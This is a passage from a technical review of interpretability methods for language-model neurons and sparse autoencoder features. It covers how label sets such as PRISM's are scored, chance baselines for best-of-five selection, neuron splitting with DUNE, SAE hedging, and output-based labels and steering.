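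| Features | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, mean of five | Existing label | Output-Centric label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 (0.78–0.91) | 0.65 (0.61–0.69) | 0.64 (0.56–0.73) | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 (0.63–0.78) | 0.52 (0.48–0.55) | 0.59 (0.51–0.67) | 0.55 (0.46–0.64) |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 (0.53–0.61) | 0.51 (0.50–0.53) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) | 0.57 (0.53–0.62) |
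| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.54 (0.45–0.62) | 0.43 (0.39–0.46) | 0.62 (0.53–0.72) | 0.58 (0.49–0.67) |

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* emphasises the best scores, which put PRISM well ahead on neurons. On SAE features, PRISM's best scores tie with Output-Centric's for GPT-2 Small and come last for Gemma Scope, though the confidence intervals overlap. PRISM's mean scores are level with those of the existing labels on GPT-2 XL and lower on the other three models.

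The mean of 0.43 for Gemma Scope is odd because its whole confidence interval is below 0.5. On average, texts written to fit PRISM's labels activated the features less than random control texts did. Wrong labels alone wouldn't explain this, since they should score about 0.5. The generated texts may also differ from the controls in style or length. A feature that responds to style would then activate more on one set of texts regardless of the label, and an uninformative label would no longer score 0.5. The best test would be to score random labels on the same features, but the paper reports that check only for GPT-2 XL.

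### Five attempts against one

For that check, the team gave each GPT-2 XL neuron five labels that PRISM had written for other features of the same model. They also made a set of uninformative labels by filling the groups with random sentences, marking random words in them and having the explainer label the result. A good scoring method should give both kinds of label about 0.5.

| Labels for GPT-2 XL neurons | Best of five | Mean of five |
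|---|---|---|
| PRISM's own | 0.85 (0.78–0.91) | 0.65 (0.61–0.69) |
| From other features | 0.65 (0.56–0.74) | 0.52 (0.48–0.57) |
| From random sentences | 0.68 (0.59–0.76) | 0.54 (0.50–0.58) |

Labels that have nothing to do with the neuron score close to 0.5 on average, but 0.65 or 0.68 when the team keeps the best of five. That is at least as high as the 0.64 that Bills and colleagues' real labels got with one attempt each, so the comparison between 0.85 and 0.64 is unequal.

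The arithmetic is simple. If a wrong label has a 10% chance of a high score by luck, the chance that at least one of five wrong labels gets a high score is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

This assumes that the five scores are independent. Scores for labels of the same feature are probably somewhat correlated, which would lower the true figure. The effect is even larger for the MAD. PRISM's best-of-five labels had a positive MAD for 92% of GPT-2 XL neurons, compared with 65% for the single labels. But if each label's MAD were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least one of five independent labels would have a positive MAD 97% of the time.

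Some of the luck comes from using only 10 generated texts. If those texts were no different from the controls, the AUC would have a standard deviation of

√((10 + 1,000 + 1) / (12 × 10 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.09

and the highest of five independent scores would average about 0.61. Random labels may also do well because they happen to overlap with what the neuron responds to, which is likely for a label such as "personal updates". Researchers could separate these causes by choosing the best label with one batch of texts and scoring it with another. A label that was merely lucky would then fall back towards 0.5, while one with some real overlap would not.

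PRISM's labels contain real information about the neurons. Their best-of-five score is 0.20 above the 0.65 that labels from other features get, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The single labels score 0.12 above one random label, which scores 0.52 on average. As a rough correction, subtracting these chance scores shrinks the gap between the two methods from 0.21 to 0.08. This may understate PRISM's advantage, since there is less room for improvement above 0.65 than above 0.52.

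It would also be a mistake to rely on the mean alone. Suppose that a feature responds to two concepts and PRISM finds both, with AUCs of 0.85, but also writes three useless labels that score 0.50. The mean is

(2 × 0.85 + 3 × 0.50) / 5 = 0.64

The set's mean score is the same as the score of the single labels, even though the set contains two good labels. Taking the mean penalises a correct label when others in its set are weak, which is a particular problem for PRISM because it always produces five labels. But the weak labels are also a problem for the reader, who isn't told which two are good. A method that dropped the other three would deserve a higher score, and it would get one under the mean.

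Some scores, such as the correlation score that Liu and colleagues use to refine NeuronScope's labels, test each label against all of a feature's activity. If the feature responds to two concepts, a perfect label for one cannot predict the activity that the other causes. Both the best label's score and the mean score would therefore understate how well a set of labels covering both concepts describes the feature.

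An experiment with the number of groups gives a more equal comparison. When the PRISM team made a single group for each GPT-2 XL neuron and wrote one label for it, the average AUC was 0.75. The results for larger sets show how the two scores pull apart:

| Labels per neuron | Best | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

With one label per feature, PRISM scores 0.75 and the method of Bills and colleagues scores 0.64, so about half of PRISM's original lead doesn't come from having several labels. It could come from a newer explainer or better sampling of texts. Using the best of five labels instead of one adds another 0.10, but even when the labels are taken from other features, the best of five scores 0.13 above the average label. The 0.10 increase is therefore not good evidence that the extra labels describe further concepts,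 though they may well do so.

The model that writes the test texts matters too. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote both PRISM's labels and the texts for testing them, so even when a label was vague, the texts may have matched the concept it was written to describe. The team repeated the GPT-2 XL test with three other models writing the texts.

| Writer of the test texts | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, mean of five | Bills and colleagues' label |
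|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Phi-4 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The team concludes that PRISM outperforms the single labels whichever model writes the texts. This is true of PRISM's best scores, but its mean scores are slightly lower than the single labels' with all three alternative writers, by differences well within the margin of error. With Qwen3 32B, PRISM's best-of-five score is only 0.04 above the single label's, and picking the best of five attempts could easily produce that lead by chance.

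### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would give the single-label and multi-label methods the same number of attempts or the same number of words. If the multi-label method writes five labels and keeps the best, the single-label method should also write five, and both should choose their best label before the final test. To compare complete descriptions, the test could compare five four-word labels with one twenty-word label. The word limit matters because a longer single label can also score better. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that joining a neuron's top three labels into one improved its CoSy score, though the joined label was sometimes overcomplicated or made up of synonyms.

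The activating texts should be new to both explainers. They should also come from the whole range of activation, because otherwise a label set could score well by covering only the strongest concept. The inactive texts should include close negatives for every label. In the Socrates example, negatives about Plato would test only one of the two labels, so testing "Los Angeles" would also require texts about San Diego.

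The main result should be the precision and recall of the union of the labels, with F1 if a single number is needed. Generated texts can still help. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on texts written to fit a label and recall on existing texts that activate the neuron, then combining the two into F1, as *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* did for single labels. For a label set, the precision test would check each label separately and identify the useless ones. The recall test would show how much of the feature's activity the set leaves out, which CoSy does not measure.

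Each method needs a baseline of random labels, with as many labels per feature as the method uses. Zhang and Wang ask for something similar when they judge single labels for DAME, their measure of how monosemantic an SAE is. They require a label to predict a feature's activity on new texts better than an uninformative baseline does. Using more labels raises this baseline a lot. Suppose a random label matches 10% of all texts, active or not. Tested on 100 active and 100 inactive texts, it has an F1 of 20 / (20 + 90 + 10) = 0.17. The union of five such labels matches about 41% of the texts, and its F1 is 82 / (82 + 59 + 41) = 0.45. An F1 of 0.45 would therefore be well above chance for a single label but no better than chance for a set of five.

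## Splitting the feature instead of listing its meanings

A set of labels describes a polysemantic feature more fully but leaves the feature unchanged. Researchers can instead replace the feature with several cleaner ones and give each a single label. They can divide a neuron according to what makes it activate, or train an SAE on the whole layer. If this works, each concept has its own activation, so a researcher can test the labels "Socrates" and "Los Angeles" separately and reduce one concept's activation without affecting the other.

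### Dividing a neuron by its causes

PRISM groups texts by meaning, so it can put texts that activate a neuron for the same reason in different groups. Splitting by cause groups inputs by which units in the previous layer activated the neuron. This method assumes that unrelated concepts activate the neuron through different units.

Dreyer and colleagues used this idea in PURE in 2024. They grouped the routes with k-means and left the network unchanged. Their "virtual" neurons help with analysis, but as Bağcı and colleagues point out, nobody can adjust one directly. Alex Foote's *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, also from 2024, applied a related idea to GPT-2 Small. Foote grouped the texts that activate a neuron, using the model's own activations and weights instead of a separate embedding model. This makes the neuron easier to label but does not split it.

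Bağcı and colleagues' method, DUNE, turns the groups into working units. Before the activation function, a neuron's value is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations plus an offset, so each earlier unit contributes its activation multiplied by its weight. Suppose a neuron has three inputs with weights of 2, 2 and 1 and no offset. A text about Socrates gives the inputs activations of 2, 0 and 1, and a text about Los Angeles gives them 0, 2 and 1.

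| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions, Socrates text | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Contributions, Los Angeles text | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Weights of the "Socrates" subunit | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | |
| Weights of the "Los Angeles" subunit | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | |

The neuron's value is 5 for both texts, but the contributions differ. DUNE collects the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, scales each list of contributions to the same length so that only the pattern matters, and groups the lists with HDBSCAN. It then creates one subunit per group. If an earlier unit matters clearly more to some groups than to the rest, its weight goes to those groups' subunits. Otherwise, all the subunits share it equally, as with input 3. DUNE tries 20 definitions of "clearly more" for each neuron and keeps the one that best separates the subunits.

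Finally, DUNE adds the subunits back together. For the Socrates text, their values are 4.5 and 0.5, which sum to the original 5. The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so the sums match for every input and the rest of the network receives exactly what it did before.

DUNE can separate concepts that an SAE on the same layer cannot. In Bricken and colleagues' one-neuron network, for example, A and B produce the same activation but might arrive through different inputs. However, DUNE cannot separate Socrates from Los Angeles if both arrive through the same polysemantic unit in the previous layer. It can also split a neuron that needs only one label. Because DUNE groups concepts by cause without testing whether they share a meaning, it could split the "cutlery" neuron into three subunits if knives, forks and spoons reach that neuron by different routes.

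The number of subunits also depends on the settings, so it is not a count of concepts. In tests on DINOv2, an image model from Meta, using each neuron's 60,000 most activating image patches gave an average of about four subunits per neuron, and using 400,000 gave about eight. Lowering the minimum group size from 1,000 to 750 raised the average to about 11. Bağcı and colleagues chose these settings to make DUNE about the same size as the SAEs in each comparison.

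### What DUNE gains and loses

DUNE left DINOv2's image classification accuracy unchanged at 84.3%. Replacing the original activations with SAE reconstructions lowered accuracy to between 77.6% and just under 84.3%, depending on the SAE. The SAE at the top of that range preserved accuracy best, but its features were harder to predict from a single concept than the original neurons were.

The subunits were also easier to describe. Bağcı and colleagues chose the best single concept for each unit and used it to predict the unit's activation on new images. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the average correlation was 10.5 for the original neurons, 33.0 for the best SAE and 34.1 for DUNE. Dividing the neurons' weights at random gave only 13.4, so having more units does not explain the gain. On another image model, ConvNeXt V2, DUNE did worse than the best SAE, scoring 18.5 against 33.0.

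The results for language models are mixed. The table covers one layer of Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google, with about 25 units per original neuron for both DUNE and the SAE. In the "odd one out" test, a judge given no label tries to pick the one text of five that does not belong, so guessing would score about 20.

| Units | Detection | Simulation | Odd one out | Activations reconstructed |
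|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 62.1 | 1.5 | 20.3 | 100% |
| DUNE subunits | 75.9 | 8.3 | 20.8 | 100% |
| SAE features (BatchTopK) | 80.7 | 7.0 | 27.8 | 94.3% |

DUNE's subunits have much better labels than the neurons they replace, but a judge that sees only the texts does hardly better than chance. Weak activity is probably the main reason. In the example above, the "Los Angeles" subunit has a value of 0.5 on a text about Socrates, because the two subunits share an input. Most real subunits are slightly active on a great deal of text, whereas an SAE sets most of its features to exactly zero. When Bağcı and colleagues counted a unit as active only above a quarter of its maximum, DUNE's detection score rose to 85.5, higher than any other method's at that threshold. This suggests that the labels describe the subunits' strong responses fairly well but miss many of the weak ones.

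One neuron in this layer had the label "text describing software development and troubleshooting", though it was also active on dialogue. DUNE divided it into 24 subunits. Eight have published labels, including discussions of whiteness as a social concept, the Middle East, biological processes and things in sequence. Three other labels cover scripts, HTML and font styles, which may be parts of one concept. Splitting the neuron therefore still produces a list with overlapping entries, although each entry now has its own subunit.

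### Why an SAE can merge concepts

If an SAE found a separate direction for every concept, its features would not need label sets. But when an SAE has too few features for all the concepts in the data and those concepts are correlated, it can reduce its error by mixing some of a missing concept into a feature for another one. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes this effect, called hedging.

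Suppose that 30% of tokens come from legal text in English, 10% come from legal text in French, and French never appears anywhere else. The SAE has room for one feature, and "legal" and "French" are directions of length 1 at right angles. If the dictionary item points exactly along "legal", the SAE reconstructs the English legal tokens perfectly but misses the French part of the others, for an average squared error of 0.10. If the item tilts towards "French" by an angle θ, the error is

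0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

This is lowest, at 0.07, when the angle is about 17 degrees. The item is then 0.96 parts "legal" and 0.29 parts "French". The feature is active at 0.96 on English legal text and at 1.25 on French legal text. If the model were later run on a French novel, the feature would also be active, at about 0.29.

Chanin and colleagues found the same kind of mixture when they trained one-feature SAEs on artificial data. When the second concept appeared only alongside the first, a stronger sparsity penalty did not prevent the mixture, because mixing in the second concept never made the feature active on extra inputs. The penalty could help when the second concept sometimes appeared alone. When the concepts tended to avoid each other, the SAE mixed in a negative amount of the second one, and the penalty made no difference.

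A wider SAE reduces hedging but worsens feature absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to cases that have their own features. For example, a feature for US cities might be inactive on New York and Detroit. A single label such as "US cities" is then too broad, even though the feature is not polysemantic.

To test real SAEs for hedging, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, then added 64 features to each and continued training. If an existing feature had been hedging, its dictionary item should shift along the directions of the new features as they take over the missing concepts. They subtracted the shift along random directions and compared the result with that of a copy given the same extra training without new features. Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but even those with 65,536 showed some.

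This does not mean that most SAE features need several labels. In the example, "legal text" describes all the strong activity, and Chanin and colleagues expect hedging in language models to look like noise mixed into each feature. But the kind of mixture affects how easy it is to find a set of labels when one is wanted. Superposition tends to combine concepts that rarely occur together, such as dice and poetry, which are easy to separate by grouping texts. Hedging on positively correlated concepts mixes concepts that often occur together, which PRISM has trouble separating because they appear in the same texts.

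### When mixing is efficient

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, make a more general argument. Two standard measures of an SAE are its rate, the average number of active features, and its distortion, the squared reconstruction error. They add a measure of polysemanticity. For each feature, they take the largest squared cosine similarity between its direction and any true concept and subtract it from 1, then average over all features. A feature that matches one concept scores 0, and an equal mixture of two scores 0.5. The hedging feature above scores about 0.08.

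Their first theorem is that, for the best possible SAE, a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the rate or the distortion. This is true of any extra restriction, since it only removes options, and both quantities may stay the same. To show when a stricter limit does raise either one, they use a toy model with three concepts, each either present or absent, and an SAE with two features. The distortion in this model is the average number of concepts that the SAE gets wrong.

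Suppose that 20% of tokens are both legal and French, 5% are only legal, 5% are only French and 30% are code. The best SAE without mixing has one feature for legal text and one for code. It misses French in 25% of tokens, so its distortion is 0.25. Its rate is 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55. An SAE with one feature for code and another for tokens that are both legal and French makes mistakes only on the 10% of tokens that are either only legal or only French, so its distortion is 0.10. Its rate is 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, so mixing is better on both measures.

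More features would remove the errors, but training that rewards an SAE for using few features at a time would still favour a feature that mixes legal and French. With separate features for legal, French and code, the distortion is zero and the rate is 0.80. With features for "legal and French", "only legal", "only French" and code, the distortion is also zero, but the rate falls to 0.60.

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that polysemanticity comes from the data, not from a failure of training. They attribute it to how often concepts occur together. They argue that correlation is only a rough guide to this, because two common concepts can often occur together even if they are independent. Chanin and colleagues found no mixing in their feature when the concepts were independent, but their SAE had an offset, which learned the average amount of the missing concept. Mencattini and colleagues'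 toy model has no offset, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Mathematical polysemanticity and the need for several labels are related, but one does not imply the other. By the new measure, the mixed feature in the toy model is as polysemantic as an equal mixture can be, but "French legal text" describes it completely because it is active only when both concepts are present. The Socrates and Los Angeles feature, by contrast, responds to two unrelated things separately. The hedging feature is closer to that case, since it responds weakly to French alone.

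Evidence from real SAEs is inconclusive. Mencattini and colleagues compared pairs of public SAEs for Gemma in which one had both lower rate and lower distortion, and expected that one to be more polysemantic. An automated score based on labels gave the opposite result in 89% of pairs. They take this as a sign that the score does not track polysemanticity. However, their theorem covers only the best achievable SAEs, so a badly trained one could have higher rate, distortion and polysemanticity without contradicting it.

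### The features that supply most of the activation

Most evaluations count all features equally, though a feature that is slightly active on rare inputs matters less than one that supplies much of the activation on every token. Zhang and Wang rank features by dominance, which is a feature's share of the SAE's total activation on each token, averaged over many tokens. If only three features are active on a token, at 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In a typical SAE with thousands of features, the ten most frequently active ones supply 7.8% of the activation.

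Their test, DAME, takes 20 features from each quarter of the dominance ranking. The explainer reads a feature's 20 most activating texts and writes a label of up to 15 words. The judge then sees the label and three new texts, one each with high, medium and low activation, and ranks them by how strongly they should activate the feature. It does this 20 times per feature. The score is the share of completely correct rankings, and guessing would give about 17%.

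Unlike detection, this test requires the judge to predict how strongly the feature responds, so even a good label for a monosemantic feature can get a middling score. Suppose the feature responds only to Socrates, and the text with the lowest activation does not mention him. The label "Socrates" lets the judge identify that text but not order the other two, so the judge is right half the time. If the feature instead responded equally strongly to Los Angeles in 40% of its activating texts, the judge would be right only about 33% of the time with the same label.

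Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs and over 28,000 features. The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, and the rest scored 64.1%. The dominant features scored lower in 65.2% of SAEs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The difference is very unlikely to be an accident, but it is small, at about half a question out of 20, or 0.28 standard deviations. If the whole gap came from features like the one in the example, the share of polysemantic features would be about 13 percentage points higher among the dominant features than among the others. This estimate is rough at best, because real labels and features vary far more than the example does.

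The average also hides large differences between SAE designs, which vary mainly in how they keep most features at zero.

| SAE design | Score of the most dominant quarter | Difference from the other features (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 |
| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 |
| P-anneal | 67.1% | −3.2 |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 |
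| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 |

The gap is more than one standard deviation in BatchTopK SAEs, which keep a fixed average number of features active, but it is not significant in JumpReLU or Gated SAEs. Zhang and Wang suggest that this may be because their settings left too many features active at once in those two designs. They also trained 105 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, where they could control how many features were active. In these SAEs, the dominant features were significantly less monosemantic in all 15 JumpReLU models but only three of the 15 Gated ones, so the results support their explanation much more strongly for JumpReLU.

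The artificial data also partly addresses the objection that dominant features may be harder to describe in 15 words even if they are not polysemantic. Because the concepts are known, the comparison needs neither labels nor a judge, and 71 of the 105 SAEs still showed a significant gap. In real models, the gap remained when Zhang and Wang allowed longer labels and when they compared features that were active equally often.

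These findings are compatible with PRISM's, in which SAE features from Gemma Scope had the most similar labels of the four groups tested. PRISM compared features from different models, while Zhang and Wang compared features within each SAE, so Gemma Scope's features could be cleaner than most neurons even if its dominant features were slightly worse than its others. A random sample of 60 features, the size of PRISM's, would also include only about 15 from the most dominant quarter, too few to reveal a gap of two points. Gemma Scope also uses the JumpReLU design, which showed no gap in the main results. However, extra tests on public SAEs for larger models, including Gemma Scope's for Gemma 2 9B, found the gap in some of these SAEs.

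SAEs therefore reduce the need for label sets but don't eliminate it. For most features, a single accurate label is a reasonable starting point. Dominant features deserve a closer check, particularly in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, because mislabeling one misdescribes more of the model's activity.

### Splitting or listing

A label set only has to be written and tested. Splitting takes more preparation, but not always more computing. DUNE took 26 to 30 hours on one A100 GPU to process a layer of 768 neurons in DINOv2. That is about two minutes per neuron, compared with nine for PRISM, whose time includes writing the labels. A split layer also has many more units to label. DUNE split the 640 neurons in the Gemma layer into about 16,000 subunits, though labelling them all with the standard procedure would probably cost less than $20.

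Duplicates are a more serious problem. DUNE divides each neuron separately, so subunits of many neurons may respond to the same concept. SAEs can also produce duplicates. Zhang and Wang found that, in a typical SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had about 1.6 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. In one SAE for Pythia 160M, one feature responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "his" and "whose". The two would get different labels and are rarely active together, but adding either one's direction to the model's activations changed its predictions in almost the same way.

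Splitting has a clear advantage when the aim is to change one concept without affecting the others. Bağcı and colleagues tried to remove an object, such as a cake, from a model's descriptions of images without losing the other objects. At each method's best setting, DUNE removed the target from 69% of descriptions and kept 56% of the other objects. The best SAE removed 53% and kept 60%, and the original neurons removed 55% and kept 41%. Listing several labels for a neuron would not have improved the neurons' result, because turning a neuron down affects every concept on its list.

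It is less clear whether the model itself uses the new units. An SAE's features depend partly on the training run. When Bağcı and colleagues trained each kind of SAE three times on the same data, the average similarity between matching features was 87% for the most stable design but only 13% for the standard one. Features that change this much between runs are unlikely to be units the model uses. DUNE's subunits were 92% similar across runs, but DUNE had an easier test because it has no random starting point.

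DUNE's subunits reflect a real difference in how the network arrives at a neuron's value, but the next layer receives only their sum. If Socrates and Los Angeles both give a neuron a value of 5, later layers can distinguish them only by using other neurons. The label "Socrates" correctly describes one of the neuron's causes, but "Socrates or Los Angeles" better describes what the neuron passes on.

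## Whether the labels describe what the feature does

Nearly all the labels described so far come from texts that activate a feature, so they describe when the feature is active. That is enough for detecting a concept, but anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour also needs to know what the activity causes, which can be different. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on sentences about business and competition but makes the model more likely to write about war. Both descriptions are right, and together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

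### What a feature reads and what it writes

Most SAEs have two separate sets of weights for each feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) explains that the encoder weights determine what switches a feature on, while its dictionary item is what it adds to the model's activations when it is on. A neuron likewise has incoming and outgoing weights. Labels based on activating texts describe only what switches the feature or neuron on.

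The outgoing weights are the same whichever concept activated the feature. Turning up a neuron that responds to Socrates and Los Angeles therefore adds the same vector to the model's activations whatever the text, and it could push the model towards philosophers and Californian cities at once. But later layers combine this vector with information from the rest of the text and may cancel part of its effect. In the three-concept network described earlier, dice and poetry both raise the first stored number by 0.5. The table shows how strongly the network recovers each concept if a researcher then adds to that number.

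| Text | No change | Add 0.5 | Add 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About dice | Dice 1, poetry 0 | Dice 1.25, poetry 0 | Dice 2, poetry 0.5 |
| About poetry | Dice 0, poetry 1 | Dice 0, poetry 1.25 | Dice 0.5, poetry 2 |
| About neither | Dice 0, poetry 0 | Dice 0.25, poetry 0.25 | Dice 1, poetry 1 |

A small increase strengthens only the concept already in the text, while a large one also adds the other. If the text contains neither, any increase produces both. The labels "dice" and "poetry" would therefore predict the effect well in some conditions and badly in others.

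Steering means changing a feature's activation to influence the output. In real models, its effects also depend on its strength. Ronge and colleagues steered a feature labelled as references to coffee's effects on health. Steering worked well at a strength of 5, gave unexpected results at 6 and broke the model's output at 8. Steering another feature, labelled as mentions of tennis, produced text about other sports.

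A good input label may even be a poor guide to which features are worth steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) compares two scores, both based on the tokens that a feature's direction should promote. The input score measures how well these tokens match the ones that activate the feature, and the output score measures how well they match its effect on generated text. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that Paulo and colleagues found that several input-based scores correlated negatively with a score based on intervention.

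### Labels based on a feature's output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to label the outgoing side. The first, VocabProj, uses only the model's weights. A language model's last step multiplies its activations by a grid of weights, *W*, to give every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce it next. VocabProj applies this step to the feature's direction *v* alone:

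w = W · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model normally applies first. The largest entries of *w* belong to the tokens the feature promotes, and the smallest belong to the tokens it suppresses. An explainer reads the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens and writes a label.

The second method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random prompts, each 32 tokens long. It then holds the feature at a high value, runs the model again and ranks tokens by the average change in their logits. The explainer labels the feature from the 20 tokens at each end of the ranking.

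To test a label against the feature's effects, the team steered the feature at four strengths while the model continued three short openings, such as "I think". They did the same with two randomly chosen features. A judge read the label and picked which of the three sets of texts matched it, so guessing would be right a third of the time. In a separate input test, the team checked whether sentences written to fit the label activated the feature more than neutral sentences did.

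Labels from activating texts did better on the input test and output-based labels did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both. Even so, the best output scores were only about 66% for SAE features trained on the running total of activations that passes between layers, and 45% to 50% for features inside the layers that contain neurons. (This is the method called Output-Centric in PRISM's benchmark, which tested only what activates a feature and so could not reward a correct account of its effects.)

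The team also compared the two kinds of label for 100 SAE features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23 the output label was more general, for another 23 the labels complemented each other, and for 13 they had no clear relation. A feature in the last group may need two labels without being polysemantic, because one label describes what causes the feature to activate and the other describes the effect of its activation. Anyone who put both labels into a set and measured their similarity, as PRISM does, could easily mistake such a feature for a polysemantic one.

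A polysemantic feature is also hard to label from its effects on the model's output. If VocabProj's list mixes philosophers with Californian cities, no single short label will fit the list. TokenChange averages over random prompts, so it would probably miss an effect that occurs only in texts about Socrates.

Liu and Deng tested whether such token lists predict the features' effects. They selected SAE features whose promoted tokens were closely related, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". They set each feature to zero on the text that activated it most and measured the change in its top token's logit. For comparison, they removed a feature of similar size that was active at the same position but had no coherent list. Across the layers tested in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing the selected feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and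 7.1 for the selected features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison features.

This is good evidence that a coherent token list describes something the feature does. But only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma 2 models had lists that passed the filter, and that share depends on the thresholds Liu and Deng set. Other features may work in ways a token list doesn't show, such as by changing which earlier words the next layer draws on. The check also used only one text per feature, so it could confirm an effect for one concept and miss a different effect for another.

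### Asking a model to describe the effect

An explainer can also describe a feature while the intervention is applied to the explainer itself. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, tried this on models that join an image encoder to a language model. They gave the encoder a plain white image and added one SAE feature's direction at every position in a chosen layer. They then asked the language model what was in the image and used its answer as the label. In a hybrid version, they applied the same intervention while the model processed the five images that most activated the feature.

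The table gives each method's AUC, the measure used in CoSy, on images generated to fit the labels. Overlays on the top images showed where the feature was active.

| Source of the label | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Top five images | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Both together | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Steering alone was the weakest method, but it added useful information when combined with the images. All the study's measures test which images or parts of images match the feature's activity, so they cannot show whether steering better describes the feature's effects.

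Steering also helped correct labels that named an animal when the feature responded to the background. For one feature, the label from the top images was a bird perched on a branch among blossoms, whereas steering produced a description of thin, tangled branches with dark berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two methods' labels differed most in how well they matched the active area. In Gemma 3, the labels from the top images made this mistake for 125 of them, or 42% (the paper prints 47.7%). Covering the inactive parts of the images reduced the number to 23. These were extreme cases, so neither figure is a general error rate, but a set of labels based on such images could include a bird that has nothing to do with the feature.

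Like the bottom row of the dice and poetry table, a white image contains no concept to favour one effect over another. If a feature's direction mixes two concepts, the model might describe both or only the stronger one. Running the hybrid method separately on images of each concept would show whether the effect changes with context, but Ferrando and colleagues gave the model the top five images together.

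### Effects on unrelated concepts

A feature with one accurate label can still affect other concepts if its direction overlaps with theirs. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of SAE features in Pythia 70M and GPT-2 Small that had unrelated labels but overlapping directions. They called this overlap interference and measured it by cosine similarity. If the cosine similarity is 0.4, adding 10 units along one direction also adds 4 units along the other.

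The researchers tried to influence a target feature's concept in three ways. They added the direction of an interfering feature, added a direction calculated from the token that most activated the interfering feature, or placed text that activated the interfering feature before the prompt. In separate tests, they multiplied the activations of individual neurons by factors from 0 to 20.

Their main measure, *c*, is high when the model gives most of its probability to tokens similar to those that activate the target feature. They report the relative change:

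Δc = (c after − c before) / c before

Adding an interfering feature's direction moved the output towards the target, and the shift grew with the amount of interference. In Pythia 70M, turning up a feature for surnames on the prompt "In the next week, we will go to" raised the probability of "Berlin" by 0.025 and "London" by 0.012. The token-based directions had roughly ten times the effect, but their effect hardly depended on interference, so overlap between the two features may not explain it. For each sentence, Gong and colleagues tried a range of strengths and kept the one that worked best, so the steering results are also best cases.

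They then tested whether tokens found in the two small models would affect larger ones. The table shows how often placing such tokens before a prompt raised words of the target type into the top 30 predictions of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

| Target | Target's own tokens | High interference | Low interference | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.1% | 24.5% |
| Numbers | 25.6% | 8.9% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
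| Science | 67.3% | 48.2% | 43.6% | 42.2% |

For the three types of word with the clearest results across models, high-interference tokens beat random ones by about two to six percentage points. Results for the other five types were less consistent. The effect is real but much too small to suggest that steering one feature usually brings in unrelated concepts strongly.

In the neuron tests, neurons connected to more groups of features generally had more influence on the output. For neurons connected to over 500 groups, raising the activation had a very large effect, but suppressing it had less effect than it did for less polysemantic neurons. The effect of setting a neuron to zero is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of raising its activation.

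Gong and colleagues judged whether two features were unrelated by comparing their automatic labels, which may be incomplete. One pair had labels about playing cards and about people who write economic studies. The connection was probably the word "Card", which is also an economist's surname. Two language models checked 459,229 pairs, and at least one flagged a plausible link in 27.7% of them. Some of the surprising effects may therefore come from incomplete labels, though most pairs remained unexplained.

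*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) avoids this problem by using concepts known in advance. Steering SAE features for one concept in Pythia 70M had the expected effect on that concept but also significantly changed others. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that successful steering doesn't prove that a label is complete, since the direction may combine several concepts.

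### High scores for partly random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which some weights had to stay at or near random values. They tested the labels with a form of detection scoring, using 50 activating texts and 50 random inactive ones for each feature. Labels for the partly random SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

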